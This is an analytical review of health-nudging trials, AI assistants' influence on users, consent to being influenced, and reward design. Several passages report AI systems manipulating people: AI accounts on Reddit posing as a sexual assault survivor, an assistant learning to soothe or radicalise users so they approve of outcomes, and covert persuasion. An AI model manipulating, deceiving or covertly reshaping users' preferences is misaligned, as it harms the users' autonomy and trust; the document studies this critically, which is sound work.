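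Aguilera and colleagues used a per-protocol analysis, which includes only people who took part roughly as planned. An intention-to-treat analysis, the usual alternative, counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who quit. Of the 195 people DIAMANTE recruited, the researchers excluded 13 who never installed the app or deleted it immediately and 14 whose step data were too sparse or implausible, leaving 168. They required at least 28 days of data because the algorithm needs that much to personalize.

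This is a sensible way to estimate the messages' effect on people who use the system. It is much less useful for predicting what would happen if a clinic offered the messages to all its patients, because some would delete the app on the first day. It can also upset the balance that randomization created if different kinds of people drop out of different groups. PEARL's analysis has the same weaknesses, and the study lost a larger share of its participants.

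The gains from adaptive messages also differed by recruitment source, at 31% for patients from San Francisco's public clinics and 12% for people recruited online. Among the online recruits, the adaptive group's improvement did not differ significantly from that of the other two groups. The evidence for the algorithm therefore comes largely from 63 clinic patients split among three groups. The result is encouraging for a population that few such trials reach, but PEARL probably gives a better estimate of the typical effect.

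### Effects within the hour

PEARL and DIAMANTE measure daily walking, while micro-randomized trials measure the effect of a single prompt. Among the latter, HeartSteps is now mainly of historical interest. Its first trial, in which the benefit of a suggestion faded, included only 37 adults, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*.

Early results from the second version seemed more impressive. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports that eight people took an average of 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision point than they had in their first week, when the app sent no suggestions. Seven of the eight improved. But the study had no comparison group, and PEARL's control group shows that people can easily start walking more without nudges.

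A more recent trial, VALENTINE, gives a better estimate. It sent short activity messages to the smartwatches of 108 people in cardiac rehabilitation, the exercise program that follows a heart attack or heart surgery. Four times a day for six months, the software gave each person a 25% chance of receiving a message. In *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity*, Atluri, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report that in the first 30 days, a message raised step counts over the next hour by 17% for people with a Fitbit and by 10% for people with an Apple Watch, though the Apple Watch result was just short of statistical significance. Using the person's name in a message made no difference, and neither the time of day nor the day of the week mattered consistently.

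The 17% increase applies to only one hour, so it is not directly comparable to PEARL's 4%. The Fitbit users averaged about 7,000 steps a day at the start, or about 470 an hour over 15 waking hours, so a 17% increase would be roughly 80 steps. With about one message a day, the total gain is small, and it may be smaller still if someone who takes a walk at three o'clock skips one at six.

### No main result yet for Oralytics or MiWaves

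The Oralytics trial ended in July 2024, but as of early December 2026 the team doesn't appear to have published an overall estimate of how much the prompts increased brushing. There is evidence that prompts helped at some moments, such as evenings after poor brushing, but it doesn't show the average benefit.

A later analysis suggests that poor timing could be one reason if the average turns out to be low. The app scheduled its prompts around the brushing times that participants gave before the trial began, and never updated the schedule. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,319 half-days with a prompt across 69 participants. The person brushed in 1,808 of those half-days, but in 47.6% of these cases they brushed before the prompt. Fewer than 30% of all prompts therefore arrived before a brushing session they could have influenced,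 and in those cases the person brushed an average of 2.2 hours later. Late prompts reduce the app's benefit and still take some of the user's attention.

The team has since built a version that learns when each person tends to brush, and is testing it in a new randomized trial. The researchers plan to enroll 230 people and finish in September 2027, according to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the entry for trial NCT07167875. Everyone will use an electronic toothbrush and an app that records brushing, but this time only one group will receive the coaching.

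There is even less evidence of how much MiWaves, an app for people aged 18 to 25 who want to cut down on cannabis, changes behavior. Its algorithm decides twice a day whether to send a message. In a pilot with 122 people, researchers tested whether participants would use the app and whether they found it acceptable, but had no comparison group without the app. Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues (2025), in *It felt more real*, report that participants completed 77% of their check-ins. Thirty-four mentioned, without being asked, that the app had made them more aware of their habits. One person said that reporting their use each morning had prompted them to cut down.

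That is a plausible way for an app to work, and it might depend more on the check-ins than on the algorithm. But it isn't an estimate of how much less cannabis people used. Boumparis, Haug and colleagues (2026) write in *Added value of mindfulness in a digital cannabis intervention* that similar programs typically produce small effects that fade, so expectations should be modest.

### Following advice from a general assistant

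The most informative trial of general assistants comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people to match the UK population. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to the same model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice.

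The 75.6% figure doesn't measure how often the assistant changed behavior. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed advice, because the assistant gave suggestions about hobbies too. The difference of 16 percentage points partly reflects how much more advice the first group received. The study also had no group that went without a conversation, so nobody knows how many people would have done the same things anyway. Someone who asks how to sleep better may already have decided to go to bed earlier.

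The trial gives a cleaner estimate for personalization because the researchers randomly varied whether GPT-4o was given a person's demographic details and survey answers. With that information, 77.7% of people said they had followed the advice, compared with 73.6% without it. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger in commercial assistants, which may retain dozens of earlier conversations. Instructing the model to give more actionable advice made no reliable difference.

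People didn't seem much more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% said they had followed even the advice that an AI grader rated as high-stakes, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. People were also more likely to follow advice when the assistant had flattered them more. But the researchers didn't vary flattery at random, and people who draw flattery from a chatbot may already be more inclined to take its advice.

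The advice left people no better off than a chat about hobbies. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group immediately afterward, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice reported greater well-being than those who hadn't, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. This may be because people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to take advice and to feel better a few weeks later.

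The assistant may have changed what health apps call a proximal outcome (following the advice) without changing the distal one (well-being). But one 20-minute conversation is a weak test of the effect on well-being, just as nobody would expect a single HeartSteps suggestion to improve heart health. The trial also used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, with an added filter that removed potentially harmful replies, so it provides little evidence about months of daily use of a newer assistant.

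### Language models as health coaches

In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), Hofer, Song and colleagues tested whether a health app still needs a bandit algorithm once a language model is writing its messages. Their four-week study had 54 participants, mostly university students. Each day, participants filled in a short questionnaire and wrote a few words about their situation. The app then chose at random among five ways of producing a message encouraging physical activity, and participants rated the message from 1 (not helpful) to 5 (very helpful).

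| How the app produced the message | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Fixed text, random technique | 2.62 |
| Fixed text, technique chosen by a bandit | 2.76 |
| Language model alone | 3.79 |
| Language model, technique chosen by a bandit | 3.79 |
| Language model with past messages and ratings | 3.89 |

The techniques were ways of motivating people, such as describing the benefits of exercise or the costs of inactivity. The language model improved ratings by about one point, and adding the bandit to it brought no further improvement. Interviews with nine participants suggest that the language model helped because it could respond to what people had written, while the fixed texts did not. One participant described writing a whole paragraph and getting back a request to enter the number of minutes walked.

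This doesn't show that the language model got anyone to exercise more. It also doesn't show whether a bandit that learned from step counts would add anything, because the bandit in the study learned to raise helpfulness ratings. PEARL's algorithm, which did learn from step counts, did better than random messages. The language model used one technique, describing the benefits of exercise, 60–70% of the time. Users liked that technique best, but it may not work best.

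*MindfulAgents* (2026) comes closer to measuring behavior because it counted meditation sessions, which are what the coach is meant to encourage. It compared a coach made up of several AI agents with a less adaptive version. After a standard course, participants could practice as much as they liked for two weeks. Those with the more adaptive coach averaged 0.94 sessions a day, and the others averaged 0.40. The difference is large, but novelty could explain much of it over such a short period, and more sessions don't necessarily mean less stress.

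### Why the results are hard to compare

None of these trials compares an assistant directly with a health app, and their results aren't on a common scale. The evidence that people act on an assistant's advice consists of what they said two or three weeks later, when they may have forgotten or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Such answers don't always reflect what happened. In PEARL's exit survey, 35 of 325 people in the control group rated the customization of their nudges favorably, although they had never received any. Answers can also depend on what people have been told. In Hofer and colleagues' study, people changed their rankings of the same messages after learning how the app had produced each one.

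Sensors avoid these problems but miss a lot. A phone left on a desk records no steps, and a wristband can't show whether someone had a difficult conversation with a partner because an assistant recommended it. For advice about exercise or sleep, though, researchers could make a direct comparison by giving every participant a tracker and randomly assigning them to an assistant, a health app, or neither.

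The trials are also short compared with the habits they are meant to change. PEARL lasted two months and DIAMANTE about six. HeartSteps II ran for a year, but every participant had the app, and keeping good data for that long is difficult. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* analyzed data from ten of its participants, chosen because their records were complete enough. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a planned trial, ADAPT, that will follow 150 cardiac patients for about 36 weeks and use a learning algorithm for half of them. Many people have already been using a general assistant for longer than that.

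Finally, nearly everyone in these trials volunteered. PEARL's participants already owned a Fitbit, and 86% of those analyzed were women. MiWaves participants wanted to use less cannabis. Volunteers who want to change may respond to prompts more than other people would, or they may have less room to improve. Luettgau and colleagues matched their sample to the UK population, but they deliberately studied one brief conversation, not the long, intense use behind the most serious reports of harm. Heavy users in distress would make up very little of that sample, so even a severe effect on them could leave the average looking the same.

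## Consent to being influenced

Using volunteers makes a trial easier to defend ethically, although it also makes the results harder to generalize. The participants in PEARL and DIAMANTE had agreed to let a program try to change how much they walked. People who use a general assistant have usually agreed only to the company's terms of service, which is much weaker consent.

### What makes consent informed

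Before a patient joins a trial of walking reminders, informed consent requires the researchers to explain what the app will do, why, and what might go wrong. The patient must understand the explanation and have the capacity to weigh it and decide, which a small child or someone with advanced dementia may lack. The choice must be voluntary, and the patient must be free to leave later without a penalty. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), which discusses consent to automated decisions, adds that a choice is voluntary only if the person has reasonable alternatives. If a clinic offered diabetes care only through the app, a patient's agreement would hardly be voluntary.

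Terms of service are a contract that usually covers every feature of a product, and anyone who declines them loses the whole product. People can accept them without learning that the company wants to change a particular behavior. A notice, such as a banner stating that an app personalizes its messages, only provides disclosure. An opt-out lets the influence start and continue until the person objects, so it treats people who never noticed it as if they had agreed. Trials have opt-outs too, but their participants have already chosen to join.

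The two kinds of agreement can overlap, since participants in a trial that uses a commercial wristband are also subject to the manufacturer's terms. In *Informed Consent Is Ethical Concern with Digital Health Research*, Kusterbeck quotes Camille Nebeker, a public health researcher who thinks researchers must explain those terms during the consent process because a company's handling of data can harm participants later.

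### What participants in the health trials agreed to

Google recruited for PEARL with a card on the Fitbit app's step-count page. People who tapped it answered screening questions, and those who qualified received an introduction to the study and an IRB-approved consent form. Participants agreed to share their step counts from the 30 days before they joined. They could switch off the notifications in the app's settings at any time. Google didn't tell them which of the four groups they were in.

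Lee and colleagues report that Google did not pay participants, so nobody had a financial reason to put up with the nudges. About 13.5% of the control group formally withdrew, compared with 10.6% of those who received nudges, so annoyance at the messages can't explain most of the withdrawals. Some people in the control group may have left because they had signed up for an exercise study and nothing seemed to be happening.

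DIAMANTE involved more personal contact. Participants gave written or electronic consent in English or Spanish. Staff offered help installing the app, set a step goal with them, and told them what the app was for and how often messages would come. Anyone could stop the messages by replying STOP or PARAR. According to Aguilera and colleagues, participants received $40 for a questionnaire at the start and $70 for another after 24 weeks. The second payment might have kept some low-income patients in the trial longer than they wanted, though it was for answering questions, not for walking.

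Participants could stop DIAMANTE's messages with a one-word reply, but it was harder to leave by losing interest. When a phone stopped sending step data, the system texted its owner every day, and after more than three days a researcher called. This makes sense for a trial that needs data, but someone who has quietly given up may experience it as pressure, so the easy opt-out matters.

Screening protected some people from unsuitable prompts. DIAMANTE excluded anyone who was pregnant or unable to walk. Oralytics excluded people who weren't fluent in English, had too few teeth, or couldn't use a mobile device because of a cognitive or physical impairment. But DIAMANTE required participants to have symptoms of depression, since vulnerable people can often still decide for themselves.

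All three trials enrolled only adults. PEARL took people aged 22 to 60, Oralytics took people aged 18 to 70, and DIAMANTE took adults of any age. The trials therefore didn't have to meet the US research rules for minors, which generally require a parent's permission as well as the child's own agreement. Some general assistants accept teenagers, so their developers can't avoid the question of parental permission in the same way.

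### Agreeing to a system that will change

In most drug trials, researchers don't know whether the drug will work, but its contents stay the same throughout. A learning algorithm's behavior changes during the trial, partly because of how other participants respond. Google retrained PEARL's algorithm every week on all participants' pooled data. For about the first week it favored messages about planning and the benefits of exercise, and later it shifted toward messages about people's ability to be active. No consent form could have described that shift, because the researchers didn't know it would happen.

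Researchers can describe the procedure an algorithm uses to decide when to send prompts. The public registry entry for Oralytics, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)* (2022), explains that prompts become more likely if they seem to improve brushing and less likely if they don't. Participants can decide whether that is acceptable without understanding the mathematics behind it.

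Participants also need to know the limits within which the algorithm learns. Oralytics could send at most two prompts a day, of three types. PEARL drew its daily nudge from about 155 messages that behavioral experts had written or checked. Participants couldn't know what the algorithm would choose, but they could form a fairly accurate idea of the worst it could choose, so it is reasonable to call their consent informed. An assistant can write almost anything, so users who are told that "the system learns from your responses" know far less about what they are agreeing to.

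When a model learns from pooled data, participants who leave can stop their own messages, but the model may already have used their data to change what it sends to everyone else. Kusterbeck reports that Donna Snyder, a physician at the research-review company WCG, recommends letting participants refuse to have their data reused for purposes such as training new algorithms. But the algorithm that runs the trial can't function without participants' data, so they have to accept that use when they join.

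### The target, the data, the randomization and the learning rule

Participants in these trials consent to several things at once, of which randomization is probably the least important. If the Oralytics team had not disclosed the randomization, participants would still have received a prompt on some evenings and none on others, and neither would have hurt them. Randomization would matter more if it determined whether someone close to a relapse got help.

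Consent to data collection protects privacy but does little to control influence. The quit-smoking app and the tobacco company imagined earlier could use the same information about a person's moods for opposite purposes. For consent, the limits on an app's learning rule matter more than its details, since few people would choose differently if told that it used Thompson sampling.

Consent to the target behavior matters most, because people who don't know the target can't tell whether the system serves their interests. Someone could agree to share step counts, accept random prompts and understand how the algorithm learns, and still not know what they had agreed to if the app were free to switch its aim from getting them to walk to selling them shoes.

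### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread through posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) describe the design in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. The software hid a share of friends' posts containing positive words from some users, and a share of those containing negative words from others. Each affected post had a 10–90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user, and comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

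Hiding positive posts reduced the share of positive words by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and raised the share of negative words by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had a similarly tiny opposite effect. The harm to a typical user was probably slight, but the researchers learned that only by running the experiment.

The paper described users' acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as "constituting informed consent for this research". It wasn't informed consent in any useful sense, because users had agreed to a general data policy when they opened their accounts, and nobody told them that Facebook would try to change their mood. They couldn't decline or leave an experiment they didn't know about. The only requirement for inclusion that the paper mentions is viewing Facebook in English, so the experiment may well have included minors.

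Two of the researchers had been at Cornell University during the study, but Cornell's IRB decided that the project fell outside its program because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. After the paper appeared, critics objected to the lack of consent beyond the terms of service and of meaningful outside review, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*. The journal then published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which Verma wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human research, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

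Facebook and the paper's lead author apologized. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) report in *Unexpected expectations* that one researcher received hundreds of emails from concerned members of the public, and that the reaction surprised the researchers, the journal and the company. According to a commentary on KevinMD (2014), the rules for research would not have applied, and the controversy would not have arisen, if Facebook had run the same test purely to improve its product. Users would have been no better informed in that case. Whether the rules applied depended on Facebook's purpose, which made no difference to the people in the experiment.

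### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts for four months in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts wrote 1,783 comments, and some of the accounts pretended to be people with relevant experience, including a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counselor (404 Media, *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*). According to The Decoder, the most successful version tailored its arguments to the user and changed minds 18% of the time, and nobody noticed it was an AI.

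According to The Decoder, the researchers also falsely told the language model that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy, perhaps to keep it from objecting. The researchers said the personalization used only broad demographic facts, but their registered plan called for the model to use personal information to make its arguments more persuasive.

A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the wider project the year before. The Reddit experiment was one of the project's four studies, a university spokeswoman told the *Washington Post* (Ho, 2025). The committee warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions weren't legally binding, the university told 404 Media.

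In April 2025, the forum's moderators told members about the experiment after hearing from the researchers. The researchers had apologized to them for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but argued that the topic's importance justified it (quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*). The university warned the principal investigator but stood by its approval, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

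The forum's members had arguably agreed to the target, since they had come to have their views challenged, whereas nobody in the Facebook case had asked for a change of mood. But the members had not agreed to the methods. People may weigh an argument about sexual assault differently when they think it comes from a survivor, and here the survivor was invented. So this kind of influence requires consent to the target, but that consent doesn't justify every method.

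### When influence changes what people want

Even with full disclosure, people may approve of a system's influence only because the system changed what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health leaves her more satisfied than nagging her about vegetables, so it soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, and she approves of an outcome that would have horrified her when she asked for help.

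In a second example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates seeing them at −100. Once they have persuaded him, he rates seeing more at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them counts −100 once and then +100 at every later step. If it plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is always to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Asking Bob only at the beginning or only at the end doesn't solve this. Let $\theta_t$ stand for everything that affects Bob's judgment at time $t$, and $R_\theta$ for how he rates an outcome in that state of mind. Relying on his views before or after the influence then means judging every step by one of these totals:

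$$U_{\text{before}} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{\theta_0}(x_t) \qquad U_{\text{after}} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{\theta_H}(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is what happens at step $t$, including what the AI does, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta_H$ are Bob's states of mind at the start and end. The second total doesn't limit how the system influences Bob, because the system can shape the person who will do the judging. The first can trap people in old preferences. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted, it would pull him back whenever he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues also borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that served only his original ambition would keep him writing even if it made him miserable.

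This argument is about what a system should maximize, whereas consent is a permission, so the argument doesn't transfer directly. Trials ask people to agree at the start and then let them leave, which gives them a veto both before and after they have been influenced. The unhappy poet could quit. Bob's earlier veto would protect him only if someone had warned him that he might come to enjoy conspiracy theories, and with a learning system, nobody may know that in advance. His later veto doesn't protect him, because by then he wants to stay.

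Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious requires that every version of the person prefer the AI's behavior, $\pi$, to its doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

$EU_\theta$ is the expected total rating from someone in state of mind $\theta$. Doing nothing always passes this test, and in Bob's case it is the only option that does. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that the rule would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They accept that AI will influence preferences and propose limits on how it does so. For instance, a system shouldn't set people's short-term wants against their deeper values, and people should endorse the result on reflection. But they measure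 that endorsement from the person's final state of mind, which brings back the problem with Alice. The proposal therefore relies mostly on its other limits to rule out unacceptable influence, and someone still has to decide how much influence is too much.

Another approach is to judge the process by which preferences change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) proposes that people have "preference-change preferences", or preferences about how their preferences may change. A person might welcome a good argument for vegetarianism but reject subliminal messages with the same aim. People can state such preferences in advance, and it is sensible to ask about them when seeking consent. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that AI should avoid blocking legitimate changes, which an assistant might do if it held people to everything they had once asked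 for.

Recognizing a legitimate change after the fact is harder. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with assistants, counts a change of values as genuine learning when the user has reflected on the AI's view and feels that the new value is authentically theirs. This rule is reasonable for sorting conversations, but the soothed Alice might pass it. Correcting for false beliefs helps in some cases, since someone misled about the facts may revert on learning the truth. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this only a partial solution, because some people's values really do change.

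The problem is mild for most health apps. People who join a brushing trial already want healthy teeth, and brushing for longer is unlikely to change who they are. Assistants discuss a much wider range of subjects, including moral questions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then tried to shift some of those ratings. The average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 where it argued for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where it argued for strictness. Two weeks later, the averages were 7.0 and 4.7.

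The chatbot always pushed users toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, so it may not have caused the shift. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants rated the persuasive chatbot as no more convincing than a neutral one. This evidence is indirect, because someone can recognize persuasion without finding it convincing. But if people do change their values without noticing, their later approval means little, because they don't know about the change.

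### Whether disclosure spoils the effect

The health trials give some reason to think that influence can work even when people know about it, contrary to what a designer might argue. Participants knew that the messages were meant to get them walking, and PEARL's algorithm still had some effect. However, no group received the same nudges in secret, so the trials don't show how much disclosure weakened the effect.

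Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared hidden and open persuasion among 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. Disclosure wasn't the only difference, because the open conversation was entirely about the policy, while the hidden persuasion had to wait for the topic to arise. The result does show that persuasion can work without secrecy. Kalla points out that chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations, so outside an experiment, many would decline. That may reduce the effect of an intervention, but the purpose of consent is to let people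 decline.

Disclosure may also fail to protect people who stay. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and tried to change participants' minds, but only some of them knew it was an AI. Those who knew argued back less and were more persuaded. They seem to have seen little point in arguing with something that couldn't change its mind. So labeling an AI doesn't make people resist it, though these participants still didn't know that it was trying to persuade them. Explicit warnings may not be enough either. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes despite a warning about the bias.

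Disclosure is therefore most useful before the influence begins, when people can still refuse it. It need not reveal everything. PEARL's participants knew what the study was for but not which group they were in, and a quit-smoking app can explain its goal and methods without announcing the exact time of each message. *SHAPE* (2023) notes that ethics reviewers already have to decide what counts as meaningful consent in experiments that involve deception. A technique that works only if people never learn of it, such as flattery meant to keep them chatting, is a poor candidate for an exception to disclosure.

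### Forms that nobody reads

Another objection is that consent is a fiction because people sign without reading. Consent forms are often bad, and Brian McInnis, a social informatics researcher quoted by Kusterbeck, says long, legalistic ones confuse people. Even a proper consent process can leave people unsure what they have joined. Some people in PEARL's control group rated nudges they never received, and they may have mistaken Fitbit's ordinary reminders for part of the study.

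This is a good argument against long consent forms, but a weaker one against consent itself. McInnis, Nebeker and colleagues held focus groups with 19 potential research participants, who wanted to know how the technology worked and what would happen to their data. They liked the idea of short videos and interactive tutorials, and wanted to keep hearing from the researchers after signing up. The sample was small, but the suggestions are easy to try, and an assistant could go further by answering questions and checking what the person has understood.

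Some people will still agree without paying attention, so consent can't be their only protection. Someone who skimmed PEARL's form risked little more than an unwanted notification each day. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* concludes that consent can at best justify low-risk automated systems. That seems right for health prompts too, so a quick tap on "agree" can justify less when an assistant can do more to a user.

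### What consent could mean for an assistant

An assistant could ask for consent to each behavioral goal separately. For a user who wants to drink less, it might propose to ask about drinks each evening, suggest alcohol-free plans before the weekend, and use past conversations to decide when to send these messages. The user could accept all of this or just the evening question. The goal would then appear on a list of active goals, with its methods, the data it uses, and the date it expires unless renewed. The user could end it from the list or by telling the assistant to stop, much like texting STOP in DIAMANTE.

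If an assistant asked permission for every suggestion, users would tire of it and soon agree without thinking. Someone who asks for an argument for going to the gym has already consented to hearing one. Asking for separate consent makes more sense when the assistant will pursue a goal across several conversations or contact the user unprompted.

The list would also need to include the company's goals. If the company tunes the wording of the evening question to bring people back to the app, a list that mentions only drinking is misleading. With both goals listed, users could accept the one about drinking and refuse the one about returning to the app, a choice that terms of service rarely allow.

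Easy cancellation is a problem for someone like Alice, who may want the assistant to refuse her later requests for fast food. She could choose in advance to have any cancellation take effect the next day. That would get her through a craving without binding her to a goal she has really abandoned.

Suppose a user often asks for help with spreadsheets at one in the morning and has never mentioned sleep. The assistant could remark once that it is late and offer to help with an earlier bedtime. If the user declines or ignores the offer, the assistant should drop the subject. If it instead learned which phrases get this person to log off, it would be pursuing a goal the user never agreed to and might not benefit from, for example if they work nights.

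The same user might stay up later just because the assistant is pleasant to work with. Nobody set that as a goal, so it wouldn't appear on the list. Such unintended influence does seem to happen. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with a language model as a thinking partner shifted people's priorities toward more personal values, even though the model didn't name or argue for any values. The shift was about as large as those from deliberate attempts to change values, though it had faded by the next task. People can't consent in advance to an effect that nobody has noticed. But if the company later finds that its assistant is keeping people up, it can fix the problem or tell users and let them choose.

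## Choosing the outcome the system is rewarded for

Someone who joins a walking trial agrees to a goal, such as better health through more exercise, but the algorithm optimizes a number. If that number is a poor measure of the goal, participants may get something other than what they agreed to, even when the researchers have been honest about everything. Choosing the number is therefore partly an ethical decision, and the teams that ran the health trials made it in quite different ways.

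### From the reward to the long-term benefit

PEARL, Google's trial with Fitbit users, had four definitions of success. The proximal outcome was the number of steps a person took in the 24 hours after a nudge. The reward was the change in that number from the person's usual walking. The primary endpoint, the result researchers choose in advance to judge a trial by, was the change in average daily steps between the month before the trial and its second month. The distal outcome was better health, which a two-month trial is too short to measure.

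A nudge can earn a reward without raising the monthly average step count. For example, it might get someone to take a walk today that they had planned for tomorrow. The algorithm would credit today's nudge and mark down tomorrow's, while the monthly average stayed the same. The average could also rise without improving anyone's health much. Lee and colleagues write that an extra 200–300 steps a day can improve health if people keep it up and also do some vigorous activity, but the reward didn't depend on how vigorous the activity was.

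All of these systems depend on the same causal chain:

$$\text{prompt} \rightarrow \text{proximal outcome} \rightarrow \text{distal outcome}$$

A micro-randomized trial can test whether prompts increase step counts, because the software randomizes the prompts, but it can't test whether more steps improve health, because nobody randomizes the steps. A correlation between walking and health isn't enough either, since illness also keeps people from walking. The extra steps that a prompt causes must also do as much good as ordinary ones, which they won't if people record them by shaking a wristband instead of walking.

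| System | What earns reward | Long-term aim |
|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | Seconds of good brushing, minus a cost for some prompts | Less dental disease |
| PEARL | Relative change in steps over 24 hours | Better health |
| MiWaves | Engagement with the app, from 0 to 3 | Less cannabis use |
| HeartSteps (one design) | A daily survey answer about commitment to being active | More physical activity |

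### Seconds of brushing

An early plan for Oralytics, in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, rewarded the algorithm for how long people brushed. That would have given full credit for scrubbing hard enough to hurt the gums. In the later design, Trella and colleagues score the quality of each session as

$$Q = \min(B - P,\ 180)$$

where $B$ is the number of seconds spent brushing and $P$ is the number spent pressing too hard. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 15 of them scores 115. The cap of 180 means that the algorithm gains nothing by getting people to brush for longer than three minutes. Dentists recommend two, though, so moving someone from 120 seconds to 180 still earns as much as moving someone else from 0 to 60.

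The algorithm's reward was not $Q$ itself but

$$R = Q - C$$

where $C$ is a cost that applies to some prompts when a person has recently had many. Trella and colleagues call $Q$ the true target and $R$ the surrogate reward. They trained the algorithm on $R$ but judged it by $Q$.

A reward that differs from the proximal outcome can serve the user better than one that matches it, because the bandit ignores later effects. Suppose a prompt adds 5 seconds of brushing tonight but annoys the user enough that they brush 10 seconds less over the following week. Judged by tonight's $Q$ alone, the prompt was a success. The cost term is a rough correction for the later loss.

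### Whose extra steps count for more

PEARL's reward for a nudge was

$$r = \frac{y - y_0}{y_0}$$

where $y$ is the person's steps in the 24 hours after the nudge and $y_0$ is their usual number before the trial, calculated separately for weekdays and weekends and for morning and afternoon nudges. Without that adjustment, the algorithm might have credited a nudge for someone's regular Saturday hike.

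Suppose two people each walk 560 more steps than usual. The first normally walks 5,600 steps, about the average in PEARL, so the algorithm's reward is 560/5,600 = 0.10. The second normally walks 2,000, so the reward is 0.28. An extra 200 steps from the second person would produce the same reward as 560 from the first.

There is a good case for this. Extra walking probably does the most for people who walk least, and 560 steps is a bigger achievement for someone who starts at 2,000. But it is a judgment about whose gains matter more, even though it looks like a routine way of putting people on a common scale. Rewarding the raw number of extra steps would not have been neutral either, because it would have favored people who can easily add many.

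The weighting probably had less effect in PEARL than you'd expect from the arithmetic. Everyone in the RL group got one nudge a day, so nobody lost a nudge to someone with a lower baseline. The formula mainly affected what the shared model learned from the pooled data, and the model could partly adjust for that, since people's usual step counts were among its most influential inputs. The formula would matter far more if a health service had to share 1,000 coaching calls among 10,000 people. An algorithm that maximized total reward would then tend to give the calls to people with low baselines.

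The published formula also has no cap. If the person who normally walks 2,000 steps spends a day sightseeing and walks 10,000, the reward is 4.0, equal to 40 days of the other person's improvement. Averaging over thousands of people reduces the effect of such days, but Oralytics addressed the problem more directly by limiting the reward for a single session.

### Rewarding engagement

MiWaves, the app for young adults who want to cut down on cannabis, relied on a longer chain. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, define its reward as follows:

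- 0 if the person neither opened the app nor completed the check-in
- 1 if they browsed the app for more than ten seconds but skipped the check-in
- 2 if they completed the check-in but said they hadn't thought about or used any of the app's ideas
- 3 if they completed it and said they had

This scale does not measure cannabis use. The team assumed that people who engage more with the app will use less cannabis. The algorithm would have received the maximum reward of 180 for a participant who smoked every day but completed all 60 check-ins and thought about the suggestions each time, and almost no reward for one who quit cannabis in the first week and deleted the app.

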